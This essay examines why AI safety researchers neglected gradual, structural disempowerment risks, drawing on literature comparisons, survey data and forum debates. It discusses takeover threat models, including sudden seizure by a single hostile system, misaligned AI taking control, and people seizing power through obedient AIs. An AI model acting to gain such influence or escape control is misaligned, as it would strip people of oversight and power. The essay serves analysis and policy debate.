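### What the two sides write about

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared topics instead of people, using 3,550 papers published up to July 2025. For AI ethics, they took all 1,770 papers from the AIES and FAccT conferences, which both began in 2018. They still could not find a peer-reviewed conference devoted to AI safety, so they started with 383 papers from an earlier review and added 1,397 from the websites of 35 organisations and of individual researchers. The organisations include MIRI, OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as policy centres such as RAND and Cambridge's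 Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

They first used software to find which words and topics cluster together, then listed specific risks, 60 for ethics and 56 for safety, and proposed remedies for each field. One of the two then read the title and abstract of every paper, in random order, and assigned it up to three categories. That person coded each paper once with its own field's categories and once with the categories of both fields, so an ethics paper could be classified under a safety risk.

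As one would expect, ethics papers are mostly about discrimination, while safety papers are mostly about systems whose makers specified, modelled or tested them badly. Other differences matter more for structural failure. Participatory methods, in which the people a system affects help to design or test it, are common in AI ethics but almost absent from AI safety. For example, Australians on benefits could have told the designers of Robodebt that their income varied from fortnight to fortnight. Research on how people can challenge automated decisions, and on companies that manage workers by algorithm, also appears almost only in ethics papers.

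AI ethics and AI safety researchers often have different aims even when they study the same subject. Both write about weak governance of AI, for example, but ethics researchers mainly want to know who is liable when something goes wrong, while safety researchers more often focus on keeping systems technically reliable.

In the safety literature on poor monitoring of AI, "accumulative systemic risks", the kind Kasirzadeh had warned about, were among the most frequent specific risks. So by 2025, people whom Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed as safety researchers were writing about structural danger fairly often, which counts against the claim of neglect.

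This finding is uncertain because Kasirzadeh is looking for her own concept, only one person did the coding, and an abstract may mention a systemic risk that the paper hardly discusses. Many of these papers may also have come from the policy centres in the sample, which employ people who would study institutions anyway. Even so, the finding is hard to reconcile with the claim that the field refused to think about the subject.

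The two literatures are also becoming more alike. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to turn each abstract into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how close the lists were. Similarity rose over the years, mainly because safety papers moved towards the average ethics paper, while ethics papers moved less towards safety. If mistrust was keeping ethics-like subjects out of AI safety, its effect was weakening. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mention a more mundane possible explanation, that researchers in both fields now write with the help of AI and so sound more alike.

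Both studies exclude blog and forum posts, where rationalists did much of their thinking. Christiano's *What failure looks like* and Critch's story of the production web were posts, so neither study counts the community's best-known writing on structural failure. The studies also miss the years when the habits formed. LessWrong started in 2009, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's ethics papers begin in 2018 and Roytburg and Miller's data in 2020.

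The missing posts could change the result in either direction. They might show that rationalists were discussing institutions long before the conference papers did, or they might contain dismissals of AI ethics that researchers leave out of their abstracts. Counting papers also can't explain why two researchers have never written together. They may despise each other, or they may just work in different buildings. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left funding and lobbying out of their analysis, but they say that these may be the main causes of the worst confrontations. Showing that mistrust kept structural work out of AI safety would require asking the researchers what they had read and why they put it aside.

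## Other explanations and the test of timing

Jan Kulveit, the first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, has made some progress in finding out why researchers put the subject aside. In February 2025, after discussing the argument for about a year and a half, he described people's reactions in a LessWrong post, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025). He focused on thoughtful people who could follow other arguments about extinction but somehow avoided this one. He left out people who underrate AI, whom he first called "stochastic parrots people", after a paper on language models that Gebru co-wrote. He then crossed out the phrase but left it legible. The post is a personal account, though he says his co-authors had sometimes noticed the same patterns.

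### How people slid away from the argument

Kulveit borrowed the phrase "shell game" from an earlier post about alignment proposals, in which the hard part always turns out to be in some component nobody is looking at. His conversations about disempowerment went roughly like this:

1. Kulveit explains that automation could leave people with little economic power. The other person answers that the state will redistribute the money.
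2. He explains that a state that relies less on people's labour and taxes has less reason to listen to them. The other person answers that democratic institutions and cultural values will prevent this.
3. He explains that culture could also drift away from human interests once human minds are no longer what sustains it. The other person suggests that there may be an economic or political remedy, which brings them back to the start.

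Each answer is reasonable, since states do regulate economies and culture does influence states, but each relies on a system that is itself coming to depend less on people. Kulveit saw this pattern most often among people who work on one of the three systems. Recruiting more economists might therefore help less than expected, because economists and political scientists can each treat the problem as the other field's to solve.

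He also describes a "flinch", in which someone accepts that AI could make people economically irrelevant, then changes the subject to a technical detail, such as whether machines will ever outcompete humans at massage. Others treat the argument as one they already know, such as Christiano's account of AI systems that seek influence. Kulveit counts this as avoidance too, which seems a little unfair, because his paper shares a good deal with Christiano's and Critch's essays. A reader who notices the resemblance may still have understood the paper.

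He ends the post by admitting, "Actually, I don't know what's really going on here." The reactions reminded him of other cases where money or power affects what people have trouble thinking about, or where a school of thought protects itself from threatening ideas. He doesn't mention a norm against political argument.

Several commenters thought his explanation was more complicated than necessary. One stopped after reading the summary because the scenario seemed unlikely. This reader expected AI to improve faster, power to end up in fewer hands, and alignment to be hard whatever the goal. Another said that most big theories about AI and civilisation are bad, so busy people dismiss new ones quickly. This commenter predicted that making the arguments 50% better would attract few extra readers, while a recommendation from somebody prestigious would attract many. Kulveit replied that the paper's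 introduction takes ten minutes to read and not much effort to understand. The commenter, who knew the authors and had spent 20 to 30 minutes on the paper, had still found it difficult.

These are good explanations for why people ignore an argument. Kulveit replied that he was instead describing the particular ways people engage with it. He added that those ways seemed "somewhat specific to the crowd over-represented here", and that people elsewhere respond differently. If he is right, some cause is specific to the community, but it could as easily be the members' technical training as their dislike of politics.

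### Sudden takeover

People who expect one AI system to seize control within days or weeks have little reason to study how companies and governments might change over decades. If this belief caused the neglect, the neglect should have declined as fewer people held it.

The best evidence about the belief comes from *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), which reports the views in August 2020 of 75 of the 135 AI safety and governance researchers invited to take part. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated the probability of several ways it could have happened. In the "Superintelligence" scenario, a single hostile system quickly becomes capable of dominating the world. The other scenarios were the two halves of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, a war made worse by AI, and deliberate misuse.

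The median estimates for these five scenarios all fell between 10% and 12.5%, so respondents rated sudden takeover by a single system no more likely than the rest. The median for "other scenarios" was higher, at 20%. About 69% of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for the single-system scenario since entering the field. But that scenario had received far more scrutiny than the others, almost all of which had become prominent only in the previous four years or so.

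By 2020, then, most of these researchers had moved away from the belief, but their field's writing did not yet reflect the change. The belief probably explains much of the early neglect but less of the later neglect. The numbers are rough, because respondents' median confidence in their answers was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. They also don't show that researchers had turned to political economy, and the median respondent still gave a total of 50% to the three scenarios in which misaligned AI takes control.

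### One AI and one owner

MIRI's research agenda offers a related explanation. Critch dates it to 2015, but MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* announced it on 23 December 2014. Critch thought it sensible to begin with one AI serving one person, since mathematicians learn to start with the simplest nontrivial example. He suspected MIRI's friends later defended this starting point too strongly because outsiders were dismissing the whole subject. Andrew Ng, a leading AI researcher, was comparing worries about advanced AI to worries about overpopulation on Mars. When critics said such things, it seemed more urgent to insist that a powerful AI could have the wrong goals than to ask how people would share control of it.

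In their agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014), Soares and Fallenstein warn that total control of a superintelligent system could put "unprecedented power into the hands of a small few". They say designers should consider systems that act in the interest of all humanity, but they largely set aside the philosophical questions. They also mention that teams may have incentives to cut corners. They had evidently thought about these dangers and chosen to work on other problems.

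They say they chose problems on which researchers could make progress immediately, that few others were studying, and that bore on alignment in particular. They considered methods for proving that a program is correct crucial, but left them out because plenty of people already worked on them. They also preferred research that nobody could safely leave to a later AI. A reader who applied these tests to lobbying law or company ownership would probably have rejected both, even with no aversion to politics.

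If MIRI's starting point caused the neglect, work on many AI systems with many owners should have grown as researchers with other agendas gained influence. That is roughly what happened between 2019 and 2021, with Christiano's essay, Critch and Krueger's agenda and the production web. But those authors still said little about who writes the rules, so MIRI's starting point explains the neglect of competition between AI systems better than it explains the neglect of political economy.

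### Problems nobody knew how to solve

Critch had complained that people treat a problem as unreal until they can picture a solution. A technical researcher admitted to something similar in a comment on the Alignment Forum copy of Kulveit's post. He hadn't read the paper, but he had heard much the same argument the previous October and thought it important and hard to refute. He had plenty of ideas for technical alignment but none for disempowerment, and he noticed "an impulse to dismiss" disempowerment so that he could justify continuing his alignment work. He still thought he was right to continue, because the work was going well, but he suggested that others consider switching.

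This is only one person's testimony, but it describes the mechanism first-hand, and politics plays no part in it. Another commenter on the LessWrong version thought that most people consciously preferred to focus on other dangers because those seemed more obviously real and "more shovel-ready". The commenter wanted a detailed picture of how a state would change over five years instead of short examples that each illustrate one step.

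David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and another of the paper's authors, agrees about the difficulty. He used the same word in answer to a reader's question, writing that gradual disempowerment is "much less shovel-ready as a discipline". In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025, he said that preventing an ordinary loss of control was still massively underfunded. He said that working out how to align a whole civilisation was even more neglected relative to its importance, but much harder to make progress on. He also pointed out that nobody opposes better institutions, so in one sense they are not neglected, but he thought too few people were asking how institutions should work once AI can do everything people do.

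Duvenaud has started some of the groundwork. He described a plan, led by his co-author Deger Turan and others, for an index that would measure how much influence people are losing. He was also helping to train a language model only on text written before about 1930. Researchers could test how well it predicts later headlines, then use the same method with a current model to forecast the 2030s.

If a lack of workable projects caused the neglect, the subject should grow as projects like these appear, whatever forum moderators do.

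### Leaving it to later AI

Some alignment researchers told Kulveit that disempowerment was not a priority, because either aligned AI would solve it or everyone was doomed anyway. He was tempted to reply that humans would then stay in control by doing whatever the AI told them, but he admitted that this was a straw man. An aligned AI smarter than humans might well find better institutions.

His real objection is about who will own that mind. He expects a powerful company or government to build the most capable systems, after weaker AI has changed that institution's incentives and made people less relevant to it. An AI that serves this owner faithfully might have no reason to give ordinary people their influence back. He concedes that the argument matters most if no AI suddenly seizes control first.

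Other people have considered the argument for gradual disempowerment and rejected it. In a later LessWrong exchange, a critic argued that the convincing versions either need misaligned AI or end with power in the hands of a few humans. The critic asked why people couldn't have an obedient AI invest their money so that they kept up with the growing economy. A defender replied that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI or Anthropic. Somebody else pointed out that the same laws would restrict AI systems at least as much, so they would concentrate wealth among the people allowed to invest rather than pass it to machines. The objection is a good one, and some of what looks like avoidance is disagreement about which danger is greater.

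Researchers who were counting on later AI to handle the subject would keep neglecting it until they lost confidence in that plan. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because there is no obvious date when that would happen.

### Money, careers and missing economists

Kulveit thinks it is not in the leading AI labs' interest for their researchers to engage deeply with his argument. The labs' founders worried about the technical risks of advanced AI and about who would control it, and planned accordingly. Those plans may be of little use if danger comes through the wider economy. Kulveit points out that *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, discusses progress in biology in detail, but on the economy says mainly that society will need a broader conversation about how to organise it. The contrast is real, but Amodei trained as a biophysicist, which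 might be enough to explain it.

People outside the labs have incentives too. Kulveit says that careers, grants and professional networks in AI safety have grown up around particular ways of thinking about risk, and that his argument requires expertise others haven't spent years acquiring. On the Tech Policy Press podcast, Shazeda Ahmed said that the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropy funded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, had paid for some computer science professors to spend a semester on research instead of teaching. Some of them saw it as just another grant. Funding can therefore direct research even when the researchers don't share the funder's views. If money was the main obstacle, work on structural failure should have increased once funders asked for it. By 2026 at least one had invited proposals on extreme concentration of power.

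The last of these explanations is that hardly anyone with the right training was available. Kulveit guessed that fewer than ten economists took the problem seriously, and thought an interdisciplinary project would struggle to win a grant. Duvenaud told Wiblin that most economists build models in which machines make human labour more valuable, and treat anything beyond that as unimaginable. He called himself an amateur and said he hoped his "insultingly naive" analysis would provoke historians, sociologists and economists into doing better.

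One commenter on Kulveit's post thought the shortage hardly mattered, because academic economists have almost no influence on governments' AI policies. That point concerns what research could achieve and doesn't explain why so little of it existed.

### What the dates show

LessWrong's moderators loosened their rule in 2021 or shortly after, according to Habryka. *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared in January 2025. The table lists what should have ended the neglect under each explanation, and when it happened. The last row covers the possibility that people needed to see powerful AI for themselves.

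| Supposed cause of neglect | What should have ended it | When that happened |
|---|---|---|
| Forum rule that hid political posts | Moderators loosen the rule | 2021–2022 |
| Habits formed under the rule | Members change or newcomers replace them | Gradually, with no clear date |
| Belief in sudden takeover | Researchers give other scenarios more weight | Largely by 2020 |
| MIRI's starting point | Other agendas gain influence | From about 2019 |
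| No workable projects | Someone proposes some | Only beginning in 2025 |
| Reliance on later AI | People lose confidence in the plan | No clear date |
| Funding and careers | Funders ask for the work | By 2026, on a small scale |
| Too few economists | Economists take very capable AI seriously | Few had by 2025 |
| AI too weak to seem threatening | Powerful commercial AI arrives | From late 2022 |

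If the rule about visibility was holding back writing on political economy, loosening it should have had a quick effect. A writer can publish a withheld post within days, and a paper takes perhaps a year or two, so there should have been more posts in 2022 and more papers by 2024. Nobody seems to have counted the posts. But the best-known rationalist writing on structural failure appeared between 2014 and 2021, mostly while the old rule was in force, so the rule cannot have been much of an obstacle to that kind of work.

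The disempowerment paper came three or four years after the rule changed. That is a long delay if the rule itself was the cause, but a possible one if the cause was habit. Many users didn't know that the rule had changed, and people who have avoided a subject for ten years don't become good at it in one. But a habit could take anywhere from two to fifteen years to fade, so almost any date would fit this explanation.

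Kulveit's dates give a slightly better clue. A year and a half before February 2025 was August 2023, about nine months after ChatGPT's release and roughly two years after the moderators relaxed. This fits the arrival of powerful commercial AI more closely, but it is only one paper, and the authors may have had the idea much earlier.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had the idea early, and the rule didn't stop him. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025), he wrote that he had been trying to say a version of this, which he had called the "Phase 2" problem, "for a while now, with little success". In Phase 1, people have to align AI and prevent catastrophic misuse. If they manage that, in Phase 2 they still have to find a stable arrangement in which humans keep control even though AI is better than they are at nearly everything. He hoped that a more formal and credible paper would get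 the point across.

Mowshowitz has his own blog, and LessWrong had already featured his pandemic posts. Readers could see his argument and were not persuaded. This suggests that style and prestige mattered more than moderation, much as Kulveit's commenter had predicted. Mowshowitz doesn't say whether readers found the argument too political, so the habit of avoiding politics could still have contributed.

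The timing test has a deeper weakness. Habryka says the rule changed because politics had come to matter more to the site's members. The events behind that change could separately have made people want to write about institutions, so a rise in such writing after 2021 would not show whether the rule had been holding it back.

### Did people without the norm do more?

Critch reports that AI researchers without ties to the community were easier to interest in problems with many systems and many owners. This is the most direct comparison available, and it is what one would expect if the community's habits caused the neglect.

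The same pattern would also appear if people who have already thought about AI risk are harder to persuade. A researcher who has spent years on one theory of how AI could go wrong has reasons to resist another that a newcomer lacks. Critch was also describing how people responded to him, which doesn't show whether they went on to work on these problems. Christiano estimated that AI researchers at large paid the problems less attention than the community did. Critch and Christiano could both be right if outsiders agreed readily and then went back to what they were doing.

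The two men agreed about the balance of power. Christiano thought that other people who want AI to be beneficial paid more attention to shifting it and were less keen than he was on looking for outcomes from which everyone gains. So the communities probably did differ, most of all in the area closest to politics.

People in computing are also reluctant to discuss power. Burrell and Metcalf (2024), in *Introduction for the special issue of "Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power"*, argue that the wealth, power and ideology of a small group of industrialists limit what mainstream computer science publications can print. After a conference rejected Burrell's paper on power, she looked for other people with similar papers. She and Metcalf asked contributors to the special issue for the reviews their papers had already received. Besides the advice not to name power, Metcalf remembered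 complaints that a paper was too negative about the community or generalised too much about people.

Burrell and Metcalf were collecting papers that had struggled to find a publisher, so they were bound to hear about hostile reviewers. Some of the reviewers may have been right to object, since a paper can generalise too much. Still, few of them can have been following a LessWrong rule. Burrell and Metcalf blame money and the influence of industry, as Kulveit partly does. Those causes could operate in both fields, unlike the forum norm.

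AI ethics researchers and their allies wrote much more about corporate power than rationalists did, for example in the AI Now Institute's reports. They had no norm against political argument, so this comparison supports Critch's explanation. But most of them did not ask what would happen once AI could replace nearly everyone, because they doubted that it ever would.

Economists study markets, have no quarrel with AI ethics and have never been subject to LessWrong's moderation. Yet by Kulveit's and Duvenaud's accounts, very few of them had taken up the question. Mowshowitz thought that even the economist Tyler Cowen, who replied respectfully to the disempowerment paper, had misread it. According to Mowshowitz, Cowen assumed that humans would own and control every AI system, and that the danger had to come from AI systems acting together. The paper's argument doesn't depend on such collusion,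 and Mowshowitz expects many people to let their AI act on its own because it works better that way.

Studying structural AI failure seems to require a researcher to expect AI that could do almost any job and to care how institutions depend on the people who work for them. These rarely went together, since rationalists mostly expected such AI and the critics of technology were the ones interested in institutions. The norm against political argument may have made rationalists less likely to develop that interest, but it can't explain why economists, who already had it, didn't take very capable AI seriously.

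### Political argument in 2025 and 2026

Effective altruists began to argue openly about whether they were neglecting politics. In 2025 one of them wrote on the EA Forum that staying nonpartisan harmed the movement more than its members realised, because research that depends on understanding American politics never gets done. The writer suspected that the phrase "politics is the mind-killer" had put people off. Around September 2024, after an hour or two of research, the same writer had estimated that foreign aid would be about $16 billion higher over four years if Kamala Harris won than if Donald Trump did. Trump won, and his administration cut aid heavily.

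Most readers took the argument seriously, and several disputed it on practical grounds. One doubted that the movement could have changed the election even with its full effort, and thought trying would have antagonised Trump. Another thought friendly members of Congress could have done almost nothing to stop the cuts. One commenter noted that the largest EA funder had been among the top ten donors of the 2024 election cycle. If so, some effective altruists were already heavily involved in politics, and the movement's silence was partly a matter of public relations. Another said that many people avoid describing their political work on the Forum because the EA name is toxic in some circles.

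EA Forum moderators were still moving posts about candidates out of sight in 2024, so this debate grew on a site that had not obviously relaxed its rule. Events in Washington are a more likely cause of that growth than a change in moderation.

Others argued about whether AI safety should fear being tied to a party. Some pointed to climate change, where party loyalty seemed to have produced deadlock. One replied that most countries treat climate change as a bipartisan issue, and that other obstacles had done more harm. In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (2026), the LessWrong user garrison argued that partisan support doesn't damage a cause the public already likes. Garrison recalled that when Senator Bernie Sanders came out against Flock surveillance cameras, many right-wing users said they disliked Sanders but agreed with him. Garrison also wanted more money for right-wing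 groups concerned about AI. Such examples show that a popular position can survive an unpopular advocate for weeks or months, but climate change took decades to become polarised.

LessWrong classed garrison's post as a personal blogpost, so the visibility rule still applied to openly political arguments about AI in late 2026.

The wider movement was changing too. *The current AI strategic landscape*, an EA Forum post, says that people in AI safety increasingly care about social problems they used to ignore or play down. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* calls for a broad coalition to turn ordinary people's anger about AI, including their resentment of unaccountable billionaires, into political action.

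Most of this argument is about tactics, such as which candidates to support and which allies to seek. It shows that the taboo on politics has weakened, but a movement can become very good at elections without learning how ownership and law shape what AI companies do. Research on the concentration of power is closer to what Critch thought was missing. The 2026 LessWrong post on that subject draws on political science about how democracies begin and how states protect themselves from coups. It suggests, for example, that governments should require several parties to authorise any important action by an AI, so that nobody can seize power with a few obedient AIs. It also says that speakers at alignment workshops now mention the problem regularly. But very few people worked on it full-time, about five years after LessWrong's moderators relaxed their rule.
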